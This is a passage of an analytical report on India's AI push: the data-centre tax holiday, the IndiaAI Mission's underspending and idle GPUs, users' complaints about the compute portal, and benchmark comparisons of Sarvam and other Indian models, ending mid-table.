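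Suppose an Indian subsidiary spends ₹100 crore a year running a data centre for its foreign parent. Under the *safe harbour* set in the budget, the tax department accepts a profit margin of 15 per cent on costs without a detailed audit. The subsidiary therefore bills its parent ₹115 crore and pays tax on ₹15 crore of profit. At a rate of about 25 per cent, India collects a little under ₹4 crore. If the parent then makes ₹50 crore by selling the computing to European customers, India does not tax that income.

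At first the government also had to approve each foreign company and data centre individually. Sudhir Kapadia, a tax adviser at KPMG, wrote in the firm's *A silent resolve in tax policy* (2026) that this raised fears of a return to the "license raj", India's old system of permits for almost everything. According to TaxGuru's *FAQs — The Taxation and Other Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2026*, a bill introduced on 4 August dropped both approvals and let operators lease their buildings. Parliament has since passed it. IANS's *Tax Amendment Bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026) reported that the industry association Nasscom welcomed the change.

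The Indian companies Yotta and ESDS raised concerns about the original exemption, and Vaishnaw replied that domestic and foreign investors would get the same treatment, according to Outlook Business' *Domestic Data Centres to Get Same Tax Benefits as Foreign Firms*. This seems right for the data centres themselves, which pay normal Indian tax whoever owns them. But Yotta also sells cloud services, and under the published rules it would pay Indian tax on its profits from a customer in Germany, while a foreign competitor renting space in the same building would not.

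### Why private money might be enough

Different people argue for different parts of this case. Vaishnaw wants companies to build the infrastructure in India so that its IT industry can sell AI services to the world. Kapadia defends the tax relief. Sunil Bharti Mittal, whose group is one of Google's partners in Visakhapatnam, expects India to attract more projects. None of them has called for ending the mission's computing subsidy, and Vaishnaw also wants to expand the shared pool.

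MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* (2026) says the 2026–27 budget implies that the government is betting infrastructure and electronics will bring returns faster than large public investments in models. This describes the government's choices without recommending them.

The case is still serious. Google's project alone is worth 12 times the first phase's outlay. If each advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 1 GW site could run about 500,000 of them. The mission's shared pool has 38,000 chips, many of them much less powerful.

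Tax relief can also be much cheaper than a grant. The government pays nothing in advance, and if a project fails, investors rather than taxpayers bear the loss. If the parent in the example above would otherwise have built in Malaysia, India gives up nothing and gains ₹4 crore a year, along with construction work and some permanent jobs.

But if the company would have come to India anyway, the exemption could be expensive. India's basic tax rate for foreign companies is 35 per cent, so the government might have collected up to ₹17.5 crore on the ₹50 crore profit. Google, Microsoft and Amazon made their big pledges before the budget, so the exemption can't have prompted them unless the companies knew it was coming. It may have helped turn the pledges into construction, and Amazon's extra $13 billion came after the budget. *India's data centre boom lifts IT investments, but challenges persist*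 (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the investment bank Nomura also credits the exemption with helping to lift announcements to a record.

If companies build the data centres, the state can rent computing when it needs it and stop when it doesn't. Common compute already largely works this way. The Takshashila Institution's proposed vouchers would extend this approach, while the plan to guarantee purchases for up to five years would reduce that flexibility.

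Renting as needed, however, exposes the government to market prices. The first phase's computing allocation of ₹4,563 crore would pay for about 157 million hours on a B200 at this year's tender price, but about 72 million at the December market price reported by SemiAnalysis.

### Who would get to use the data centres?

The tax holiday rewards companies for serving customers abroad. The Pioneer's *Budget offers tax holiday for global cloud firms using Indian data centres* describes the aim as making India an export hub for cloud computing. A data centre can therefore succeed commercially without doing much for Indian users.

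Google says its Visakhapatnam hub will support AI services in India and help expand tools in Indian languages (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*). It also expects Indian users to get faster responses, because their requests will travel a shorter distance. These are real benefits, but mainly for people who use Google's products. Vaishnaw would add that exports are good, since India's IT industry has relied on foreign customers for decades.

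A more serious objection is that a nearby data centre doesn't make computing affordable. With the mission's full subsidy, a university team can rent eight B200s for a week for about ₹2.3 lakh. At SemiAnalysis' market price, the same rental would cost about ₹8.5 lakh, whether the chips were in Visakhapatnam or Virginia. More supply might eventually lower prices, but cloud companies sell in a world market, and even a 1 GW site is small compared with world demand.

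A foreign company's data centre also would not solve the problem that Anthropic's customers had in June. An American order could require Google to switch off a model in Visakhapatnam just as it could in the United States. The building and the chips would at least be within the Indian government's reach, but it would need Google's cooperation to run them.

The government could require each data centre to reserve a little capacity for Indian researchers at a fixed price in return for the tax relief, since the August law lets it set conditions for data centres by rule. One per cent of Google's site would be enough for about 5,000 advanced chips. But companies have just persuaded the government to remove conditions they found burdensome, and they could build in another country if it added a costly new one.

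### Power, water and local opposition

A 1 GW data centre running at full capacity all year would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as six million Indians use at the national average. The credit-rating agency Crisil expects India's data-centre capacity to grow fivefold by March 2030, which would mean nearly 8 GW.

Vaishnaw accepts that this concern is valid and says innovation can address it. He mentioned a start-up whose technology can cut energy use by up to 35 per cent. Even if every data centre in India achieved that saving, a fivefold increase in capacity would still more than triple their electricity demand.

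Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, which is a problem in places already short of it. In October, posters in Visakhapatnam warned that people "cannot drink data" as excavators cleared forest and farmland for Google, according to *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

Google says it will cool the hub with air and run it on green energy. *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh, 2026) summarizes a Business Standard interview in which Alexander Smith, who works on Google's infrastructure and energy in the region, said the hub would use about as much water as a company office of similar size. If so, the fear about drinking water is mostly misplaced for this project. But air cooling generally needs more electricity, especially in hot weather, so it replaces part of the water problem with a power problem, and it doesn't help the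 people who farmed the land.

Heat could become a wider problem. Business Today's *Why are data centres planned in India facing a global risk* (2026) reported in June that the risk consultancy XDI had assessed the risk of climate hazards disrupting 41 planned Indian data centres. Investors expect these buildings to last for decades, and the tax holiday runs for 21 years.

### What had happened by December 2026

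Nomura found that planned investment in IT services, the category that includes data centres, reached 4.5 per cent of GDP in the year to September, up from 0.8 per cent a year earlier. That is around $180 billion in an economy of about $4 trillion. Some of the rise comes from higher cost estimates for existing projects.

Hsiao (2026) reported in *Indian states begins to tighten screws on data centers* in August that the money reaching projects had "thinned sharply since June". Companies still had capital and customers, but environmental clearances, disputes over temple land, and questions about water and the electricity grid held them up. Nomura likewise warned that power and water could stop companies from carrying out their plans.

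On 10 August, the Andaman and Nicobar Islands administration invited companies to express interest in a "green" AI data centre, then withdrew the invitation four days later, according to Business Today's *Why has Green AI/Data Centre proposal in Andaman & Nicobar been withdrawn?* (2026).

Google's project made steady progress. By late September it had 425 acres registered in the names of two companies, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026). Smith said in August that the first phase would take another 24 to 30 months and start running by the end of 2028. Naidu has since promised to open it on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day, which leaves almost no room for delay even if the first phase takes only 24 months.

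On 6 November, technology shares fell sharply around the world. Rediff attributed the fall to fears that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would bring tighter AI regulation and slow investment. When asked about the fall that day, Vaishnaw called the industry "very tumultuous".

The fall had no visible effect on Google's plans. On 1 December, Google and the Andhra Pradesh government announced that they would add hardware assembly, logistics and clean-energy projects to the hub, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). But less than a month had passed since the fall, and companies rarely abandon a site that quickly after clearing the land. Any cuts would probably come first in later phases or in projects that had only been announced.

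Mittal thinks a slowdown in the United States could help India by freeing money for Indian projects. This is possible if the slowdown comes from problems specific to the US, such as stricter rules or a shortage of power. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon pay for their data centres in both countries out of the same budgets. If investors decide that AI won't earn enough, the companies are likely to cut spending in India too, and a tax holiday is worth little to a business that isn't making a profit.

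Even if everything goes to plan, Google's hub won't open until the second half of 2028, so an Indian start-up that needs GPUs in 2027 will have to get them elsewhere.

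## Did the first phase spend its money and use its chips?

By the end of 2025 MeitY had spent less than 3 per cent of the mission's outlay, and in early 2026 only about a fifth of the GPUs in common compute were in use. The mission seems to have lacked people and organisations ready to use what it already offered. This record doesn't fit well with the view, held by people who want a larger public fund, that India's AI programme is short of money. Nor does it fit well with Vaishnaw's promise of 20,000 more GPUs, which suggests that the programme is short of chips.

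### Three years of budgets

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), for which MPs questioned the ministry about its spending, gives the fullest account. The figures below are in ₹ crore.

| Year | MeitY asked for | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
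| 2026–27 | 2,000 | 1,000 | Not yet published | Year still running |

The actuals add up to ₹276.1 crore, or 2.7 per cent of the five-year outlay, nearly 22 months after the Cabinet's decision. By 9 February 2026, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9 per cent of the outlay, according to a government reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, reported by the website veda.ng.

The actual spending figure for the full 2025–26 year should appear in the next budget, in February 2027. To reach the revised estimate of ₹800 crore, MeitY would have had to spend ₹543 crore between January and March 2026, at about six times its monthly rate over the previous nine months.

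If it managed that and also spends the whole ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27, total spending would reach about ₹1,819 crore by March 2027, or 17.5 per cent of the outlay after three of the five years. MeitY would then have to spend nearly ₹4,300 crore in each of the last two years to use up the rest.

The cuts account for only part of this gap. If MeitY had spent all of the three original budgets, it would still have used only 34 per cent of the outlay by March 2027.

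Cash payments understate the mission's activity. The Takshashila Institution puts computing subsidies at over ₹1,100 crore, which seems to include subsidies approved but not yet paid. That is about 24 per cent of the mission's computing allocation in just under two years, a much better record than the cash payments suggest.

### Why MeitY spent so little

MeitY told the MPs that the mission had spent its early period setting up institutions, holding consultations and writing guidelines, and that work had sped up in recent months. The finance ministry had cut MeitY's 2025–26 budget because several programmes, including the mission, had spent little in the first half of the year, as Business Standard (2026) also reported.

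This explains 2024–25 well, because the compute portal opened in the last month of that financial year and there were few bills to pay. It explains 2025–26 less well. By the end of December 2025, MeitY as a whole had spent 64 per cent of its revised budget for the year, while the IndiaAI Mission had spent 32 per cent.

But slow starts are common in programmes like this. MeitY's first semiconductor programme spent ₹638 crore of its budget of about ₹6,900 crore for 2024–25, according to PRS Legislative Research (2026), a non-profit that analyses Parliament's work. The government still approved a larger second phase in July 2026. So underspending in the IndiaAI Mission explains at most part of the delay to AI Mission 2.0.

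The MPs criticised MeitY for failing to get the money it requested from the finance ministry, and also asked why it had spent so little. The low spending helps explain the funding shortfall, since a finance ministry has little reason to give more to a programme with money left over. ThePrint (2026) reported that the committee also saw unrealistic budgets and late releases of funds as obstacles. If funds arrived late, some projects may have been short of money even though the mission as a whole had unspent funds.

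Rohit Kumar, founder of The Quantum Hub, a public policy consulting firm in Delhi, told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that the programme appeared to have lost momentum at a critical stage. Earlier talk of expanding it to ₹20,000 crore had given way to tighter budgets, which he thought could slow progress while Indian AI still needed sustained support.

Kumar has a point about continuity, because a team planning two years of work needs to know that it will still have a subsidy next year. But MeitY was struggling to spend the smaller budgets, so a larger one alone wouldn't have restored momentum.

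Ankush Sabharwal, who runs the Indian AI company CoRover, defended the ₹1,000 crore budget in the same article. He said it was 25 per cent more than the ₹800 crore spent the year before. The ₹800 crore was the revised estimate rather than the amount spent, and MeitY probably spent less. If so, the increase over actual spending is larger than he said, which strengthens his argument.

*AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* (TelecomLive, 2026) reports that officials also defended the smaller budget as part of a deliberate strategy. It is unclear whose strategy this was, because MeitY had asked for ₹2,000 crore.

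This record weakens the case for the proposed ₹20,000 crore fund, which would last 58 years at the mission's spending rate between April and December 2025. The comparison is partly unfair because the government could pay a few model builders much faster than it can process hundreds of small applications. But that is a reason to give larger grants to fewer teams, which the government could start doing with the money it already has.

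Components other than computing were also slow. MeitY's targets for 2025–26 included 120 laboratories and support for 100 deep-tech start-ups. Only 27 laboratories were open in February 2026, according to the government's reply to the Rajya Sabha, and the only result PIB listed for start-up financing was the programme that helped ten companies in Europe. This slow progress also complicates Sahdev's proposal to put more money into data, since he argues that the mission's problem is what it buys, not how much it spends.

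The same reply listed each component's allocation but not its spending, so it doesn't show whether the datasets platform had spent its ₹199.55 crore. If it hadn't, more money for data could also go unspent.

### What 93.18 lakh GPU-hours can show

On 22 July 2026, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the government had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) GPU-hours, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reported that the government repeated both figures two weeks later.

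A year has 8,760 hours, so 38,000 GPUs running non-stop could supply about 333 million GPU-hours. The sanctioned total is 2.8 per cent of that. Taken at face value, this would mean the government had arranged for 36 times as much computing as it had found a use for.

But the official total almost certainly leaves out some of the largest users. Sarvam received 4,096 H100s for six months, according to veda.ng. If they ran non-stop, they would provide about 17.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the official total for all 237 projects.

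Sarvam's bill supports this estimate. The project cost ₹246.71 crore, or about ₹138 for each of those 17.9 million hours, which is very close to the H100 rate of about ₹140 that Business Standard gives for the first three rounds of bidding.

The subsidy figures support the same conclusion. At ₹140 an hour, ₹1,100 crore would pay in full for about 79 million H100 hours, more than eight times the official total. If the subsidy covered only 40 per cent of each bill, it would support even more hours.

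Most likely, the 93.18 lakh hours went to ordinary projects, and the government counts most of its foundation-model grants separately. The period the total covers is also unclear, and a team can use fewer hours than it was sanctioned if it runs fewer experiments than planned. The 2.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how busy the chips were.

The total may still show how little computing has gone to researchers and small companies. At the average price of ₹115 an hour, 93.18 lakh hours would cost about ₹107 crore. A 40 per cent subsidy would be about ₹43 crore, or about 1 per cent of the mission's computing allocation. The Takshashila Institution's figures imply a larger sum for everyone other than the builders of generative models, up to about ₹165 crore, or about 4 per cent of the allocation.

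That weakens the government's claim to be democratising AI. Government bodies also ran 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, while academics and researchers had 27 (IANS, 2026). Some of these government projects may produce useful public services, but Vaishnaw usually describes common compute as a way for outsiders to build AI.

### How many of the chips were running?

Some of the 38,000 GPUs were idle because nobody had installed them. By June 2025, providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 then on the list, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. E2E Networks said it had installed all the chips it had promised. Jio Platforms and CtrlS had installed none and told the government they still had until August, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

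The best evidence on use comes from a letter IndiaAI sent to the providers, which The Economic Times reported and veda.ng summarises. Providers had committed 33,099 GPUs, and IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to users. The users were running 7,418, or 22 per cent of those committed. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also reported in March that only a fifth were in use.

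At that rate, users would get through 93.18 lakh GPU-hours in about 52 days, which is another sign that the official total is incomplete.

The 22 per cent figure may exaggerate the waste, because it includes chips that providers had promised but not yet installed. If the number installed had stayed at 17,300 since June 2025, 43 per cent of installed chips would have been in use and more than half would have been idle. Providers had probably installed more since then, so the true share in use was presumably between 22 and 43 per cent.

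About 20,500 of the committed GPUs had no user, and another 5,200 had users who weren't running them. TelecomLive blames long installation times, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The users of the 5,200 had already been approved, but some may have been waiting for their provider to install the chips, and others may have been unable to pay their share of the bill or not ready to start.

Supporters of an Indian frontier model can reply that idle L4s in several cities are no use to a team that needs thousands of powerful GPUs in one place.

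At one point in 2025, Sarvam had 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs that IndiaAI had allocated, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*. A few more customers like Sarvam could use much of the pool, if the chips were the right type and close enough together.

The government's plans for small firms and farmers need far fewer chips. In the earlier example of a farm-advice tool, one H100 answered about 14,500 questions a day. At that rate, about 480 could answer one question a day from each of seven million farmers. Even if photographs and speech made each answer take ten times as much computing, the tool would need about 4,800 chips, fewer than IndiaAI had assigned to users who weren't running them. Vaishnaw's case for spreading the use of AI may therefore be sound and still not justify the 20,000 more GPUs he promised.

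### What users say about the portal

The pool is short of users even though it offers H100s for less than half the world market price. For *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) asked researchers, executives and cloud specialists about the scheme. Most thought cheap GPUs were useful, but several described problems that a lower price wouldn't fix.

Users can lease the chips for only seven days at a time. Abhijeet Kate, a co-founder of the cloud consultancy digiCloud Solutions, said this limit created "real operational risk" for teams adapting a model. A team with automatic approval for 5,000 GPU-hours would need four leases in a row to use them all on eight GPUs. If it couldn't renew in time, it would have to save its work and wait for more chips.

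The limit can't apply to everyone, because Sarvam had its chips for six months. Outlook Respawn (2026) describes it as affecting some fine-tuning work (adapting an existing model), and lists eligibility rules and uncertain renewals among founders' other difficulties.

Short contracts also make it hard for start-ups to set their own prices. Kate said companies often promise customers a fixed price for a long period, so a sudden rise in computing costs can leave them selling at a loss. He estimated that more than 60 per cent of start-ups asking for access want GPUs for inference, such as running a chatbot. These companies need chips every day for as long as they have customers, so a week of cheap access is much less useful to them than a year of reliable access.

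At ₹140 an hour each, eight H100s cost about ₹8.2 lakh to run for a month. With the usual 40 per cent subsidy, the user pays about ₹4.9 lakh. At that rate, a start-up with ₹50 lakh in yearly revenue, the minimum for applicants who qualify by revenue, would spend nearly all of it on ten months of computing.

Larger projects wait about two to six weeks for an approval decision if the committee keeps to its published timetable. This wouldn't matter much for a three-year research project, but a start-up could lose a customer in that time. The government approved 47 projects between late March and late July 2026, or about 12 a month, which is slow for a pool with more than 20,000 unassigned GPUs.

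Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, thinks the process also favours institutions that are good at writing proposals. He would give researchers in language technology and AI safety a basic allowance with very little paperwork. He would also give a first allocation to start-ups making products of public value, which would have to show results to get more.

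Hari Balaji, a partner at the consulting firm EY India, made nearly the opposite case to Singh, saying that India should concentrate its subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players" because scale matters so much for frontier models. His plan would probably put the chips to use faster than Subbarao's hundreds of small allowances. It also fits the case for a large fund, while Subbarao's plan fits the government's promise of wide access.

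Subbarao also complained about reliability. He cited past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an older government AI supercomputer, and said researchers need service guarantees they can plan around. A team can lose days of work if a machine fails during training, so finishing a model on the cheapest GPUs may cost more than using pricier, more reliable ones.

Several of these complaints support the case for using private cloud companies. Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, pointed out that global cloud companies offer software tools and technical support along with their computing credits. The Takshashila Institution's proposed vouchers would let teams buy the computing, tools and support together. But teams would still have to raise their share of the money, and the government would still have to decide who gets a voucher.

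Some of what these users said also supports Sahdev. Subbarao said that "50,000 H100s will not save you" if there is too little text to train on in Indian languages. He and Agrawal also worried about a shortage of skilled people. A larger data budget wouldn't provide researchers who can turn recordings into a good model.

### Foreign customers and guaranteed sales

Use of the chips may have grown since early 2026, but not enough to satisfy the providers. In October a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The official gave this as the reason for agreeing to the industry's request to sell computing abroad.

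Officials said foreign customers would have to pay more than the subsidised Indian rate. In September, the market price for an H100 abroad was $3.28 (about ₹312) an hour, more than twice the Indian rate, so providers may still prefer foreign customers if Indian demand recovers.

The foreign sales are encouraging to those who would leave infrastructure to private investors, because a chip without an Indian user can still earn money at no cost to taxpayers. But providers could give their best machines to foreign customers and make Indian users wait. An Indian university could then face a shortage of GPUs in a pool that had too many a year earlier.

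The government's guarantee to buy at least five years' worth of computing in the latest round would reduce that risk by reserving chips for Indian users. But it could be very expensive if those users don't appear. Buying a full year of computing on 10,000 GPUs would cost about ₹1,007 crore at the old average price of ₹115 per GPU-hour, slightly more than the mission's entire budget for 2026–27. If users took only 22 per cent of those hours, the government would be paying about ₹786 crore a year for idle chips.

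The actual cost could be lower if the government buys in phases, as Vaishnaw has suggested, or higher if the new chips are more powerful than the average old one. Either way, the guarantee would raise the mission's spending even if the chips attracted no new users.

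## How good are the Indian models, and who uses them?

The mission's low spending would matter less if it had produced good models. Sarvam's models are the best test, because the company received most of the early computing power and has published far more results than anyone else in the programme.

### How the government chose the projects

The government's call for proposals favoured models trained on Indian data and suited to India's languages and society, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026). Both authors work at the agency that runs Aadhaar, India's digital identity system.

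In February 2026 PIB named the 12 developers chosen from more than 500 proposals in the first two rounds: Sarvam, Soket, Gnani, Gan AI, Avataar, ZenteiQ, GenLoop, IntelliHealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics, Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab and BharatGen, a group led by IIT Bombay. Business Standard reports that these developers are building all 20 models the government has approved, 12 large multimodal models and 8 small language models.

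The table shows the main models released by 6 December 2026. A dash means that the detail is unclear.

| Model (developer) | Parameters | Released | Licence | Public support | Trained from scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 32 billion | February 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Part of ₹98.68 crore GPU subsidy | Yes |
| Sarvam-105B | 106 billion | February 2026, updated November | Apache 2.0 | Part of the same subsidy | Yes |
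| Param2 (BharatGen) | 17 billion | By August 2026 | — | Mission project | Probably |
| Varya (Avataar) | 14 billion | 12 June 2026 | — | Mission project | No |
| Speech-to-speech model (Gnani) | — | By August 2026 | — | Mission project | — |
| EKA-1 (Soket) | — | By November 2026 | — | Mission project | — |
| Dhir 2B and 5B (ZenteiQ) | 2 and 5 billion | By November 2026 | — | Mission project | — |
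| Chariot-1 (Chariot) | — | 26 November 2026 | — | Mission project | — |

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell a model without paying its developer. IANS called Chariot one of the first four teams, but it isn't among PIB's 12 names, so Chariot may be a new name for one of those 12 companies.

Most of these models are hard to judge because their developers have published few or no test scores. In August, Agarwal and Jain found that only Sarvam had published scores in several areas, while BharatGen and Avataar had published a few. The only other score they found was Gnani's 38 per cent on a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly.

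A developer without published scores may still have a good model. But public money helped pay for the work, so the government could reasonably require every developer to publish results on the same tests.

### How Sarvam built its models

Sarvam AI trained Sarvam-30B on 16 trillion tokens and Sarvam-105B on 12 trillion, according to its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The data included code, web pages, mathematics and multilingual text, and some of it was synthetic. The company spent a "substantial portion" of its training budget on the ten most-spoken Indian languages.

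Both models use a design called *mixture of experts*. Many of their parameters are split into 128 groups, or "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of these for each token. Sarvam-105B therefore uses only about 10.3 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. This greatly reduces the computing needed for each answer, but the computer still needs enough memory to hold the whole model.

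After this first stage, Sarvam trained the models on example answers and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results such as correct sums or working code. It also designed its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, to handle Indian scripts efficiently. If an Odia sentence takes 15 tokens instead of 40, generating it costs less than half as much.

Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar said at the launch that the company had built everything "from scratch, with no data dependency", according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). The "from scratch" claim is well supported, and NVIDIA, whose software Sarvam used, says the same. But "no data dependency" goes too far, because Sarvam says some of its training questions came from open datasets and that it used open-source models to filter out questions that were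 too easy or too hard.

Sarvam built some of its other models on foreign ones. The earlier Sarvam-M is based on Mistral Small, a French model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Sarvam-Translate is based on Google's Gemma 3.

### BharatGen and Avataar

BharatGen began with a much smaller model. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes training this 2.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on data that was over 25 per cent Indian-language text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that PARAM-1 covered Hindi and English, and that its successor, Param2, covers English and all 22 scheduled languages. Param2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 2.4 billion of its 17 billion parameters at a time.

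BharatGen has tested Param2 on Indian culture, reading comprehension and general knowledge, mostly in Indian languages. Sarvam reports results on different tests, so these scores don't show which model is better. One benchmark, IndicParam, includes results for both Param2 and Sarvam-30B, but some of its authors are affiliated with BharatGen.

Avataar used a cheaper method to build Varya, which generates video. It *distilled* Varya from Wan 2.2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, meaning it trained Varya to imitate Wan 2.2. Video models of this kind start with random noise and clean it up in steps, and Avataar says Varya needs 4 steps instead of 50. Avataar's chief executive, Sravanth Aluru, said ₹100 would buy 211 seconds of video, according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). At that price, a 30-second advertisement would cost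 about ₹14.

That could be very useful to a small shop. At the launch, Krishnan called Varya an answer to people who say model making can't succeed in India, but it's a weak answer because Alibaba had done the most expensive part of the work.

### Did Indian models beat global ones?

At the February summit, Vaishnaw said that India's sovereign models had outperformed several global counterparts on key benchmarks, according to Telecom Live's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026). The report doesn't name the models or benchmarks. He spoke a day before Sarvam launched its two large models, so he may have meant Sarvam's earlier tools for documents and speech.

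Those tools did have good results. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), publicised a claim that Sarvam Vision beat Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT on olmOCR-Bench, a test of reading documents. According to The AI Track's *Indian AI Startup Sarvam Debuts 105B Sovereign Model and Indus Beta*, Sarvam reported that its speech recognition model, Saaras V3, made fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro on recordings in ten Indian languages. Gemini 3 Pro was a current rival, only about three months old. Saaras still had a word error rate of about 19 per cent.

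The case is weaker for Sarvam-105B. Sarvam published nine tests against four larger or better-known models, all of which came out between April and June 2025: DeepSeek R1's May update, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Sarvam-105B came first on three of the nine:

- **HMMT**, a mathematics contest, with 85.8 against 83.3 for o4-mini.
- **BrowseComp**, which involves finding obscure facts on the web, with 49.5 against 28.3 for o4-mini.
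- **Tau2**, which simulates customer-service tasks, with 68.3 against 65.9 for o4-mini.

It came last on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. Vaishnaw's statement is therefore true of some tests and some rivals, but the rivals were eight to ten months old and mostly built for speed and low cost.

Sarvam's models did less well in independent testing. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave Sarvam-105B 18 points on its Intelligence Index in April 2026, while four open-weight models of roughly similar size scored between 22 and 33. Sarvam-30B scored 12, and its four rivals scored between 17 and 30. However, the Sarvam models use fewer parameters at a time than the models that outscored them.

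One of those rivals, China's GLM-4.5-Air, scored 23. In Sarvam's own table, Sarvam-105B beats it on 13 of 14 tests. Both results can be right, because the index includes tasks that Sarvam left out. On a hard test of using a computer's command line, for example, Sarvam-105B scored 1.5 per cent and GLM-4.5-Air scored 20.5 per cent.

Artificial Analysis also found that both Sarvam models often gave wrong answers when they should have declined to answer. For a farm-advice tool, such errors could matter more than a few points on a mathematics test.

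### How well do they handle Indian languages?

Sarvam says its larger model won 90 per cent of Indian-language comparisons with rival models. For the test, the company translated 110 English questions into 22 languages and had another AI model, Gemini 3, choose the better of two answers. Sarvam designed the test itself, and questions translated from English may leave out much of what Indians would ask.

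NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) gives a broader comparison of ten open-weight models across a range of tests in Indian languages. In October it ranked Sarvam-105B in the top three, along with Google's Gemma 4 31B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3.5 Super. The table also includes Gemma 4 26B, a smaller Google model. Higher scores are better.

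| Test in Indian languages | Sarvam-105B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | Nemotron 3.5 Super |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian exam questions (MILU 1.5) | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 90.1 |
| Facts about India (IndicQuest v2) | 51.2 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | 72.5 | 84.4 | 79.8 | 88.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82.9 | 85.0 | 83.3 | 61.1 |
| Useful answers in chat (IndiVibe) | 83.0 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 52.2 |
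| Translation from English (Indic Translation Bench) | 81.5 | 58.7 | 52.5 | 33.6 |

Sarvam-105B ranked first among the ten models on one translation test and for usefulness on IndiVibe, which appears to be Sarvam's own benchmark. Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam-105B on every measure in the other two chat tests and on two other translation tests. Even the smaller Gemma, with about a quarter as many parameters as Sarvam-105B, beat it on facts, science and exam questions.

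NVIDIA has an interest in the result, since it makes Nemotron and owns part of Sarvam. A Google model graded the chat answers, which might favour Gemma, Google's own model. But a biased grader can't explain Gemma's lead in science, where answers are either right or wrong.

The translated questions are a bigger worry. Native speakers checked a fifth of the translations that had passed an automatic review, and judged about 27 per cent of the ones they checked invalid. The researchers corrected these, but many of the unchecked translations are probably faulty too. Because the researchers gave all ten models the same questions, the faulty translations are more likely to obscure small differences between the models than to reverse large ones.

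Two other tests had similar results. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam-30B on factual questions by 13.5 percentage points in English and by 17 to 28 points in Indian languages. *IndicDBBench* (2026) tested models on turning questions into database queries, as a shopkeeper's software might do to find which customers owe money. Sarvam-105B got 20 per cent right in English and an average of 13 per cent in five Indian languages. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, got 51 per cent in English and 44 per cent in the Indian languages.

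This is a good reason to choose a model separately for each job on Vaishnaw's planned platform of tools for small firms. The platform might use Sarvam-105B to translate a subsidy notice and Gemma or GPT to search a shop's accounts. A strict preference for Indian models, which the government is considering for critical sectors, would make many small-business tools worse.

The results are also relevant to Sahdev's case for data. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA produced about 2.5 trillion tokens of text in twelve Indian languages, mostly by translating English documents with Gemma 4. It trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on this and natural Indian text. The new model scored ten points higher than its predecessor on Indian facts. But its language still read badly, scoring 2.8 on one chat test, compared with 3.6 for Sarvam-105B and 4.9 for Gemma 4 31B.

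The two Nemotron versions may differ in other ways, so comparing them isn't a controlled experiment, but the result fits Sahdev's view that translated text can't replace what Indians write and say themselves. Gemma's fluency, however, suggests that Google already has plenty of text in the twelve languages tested. Public money for data would probably achieve more in smaller languages.

There is also some evidence that adapting a foreign model can teach it about India. In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), Sarvam-M, which is based on Mistral Small, scored 60 per cent on Indian cultural knowledge, compared with 10 to 30 per cent for general-purpose models. The published scores are all multiples of ten, though, so the test may have had very few questions.

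### How far are they from the frontier?

The scores Agarwal and Jain collected in August allow a rough check of the official's claim that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the frontier models' capacity. The last column shows Sarvam-105B's score divided by the best score they found.

| Test | Sarvam-105B | Best score found | Share |
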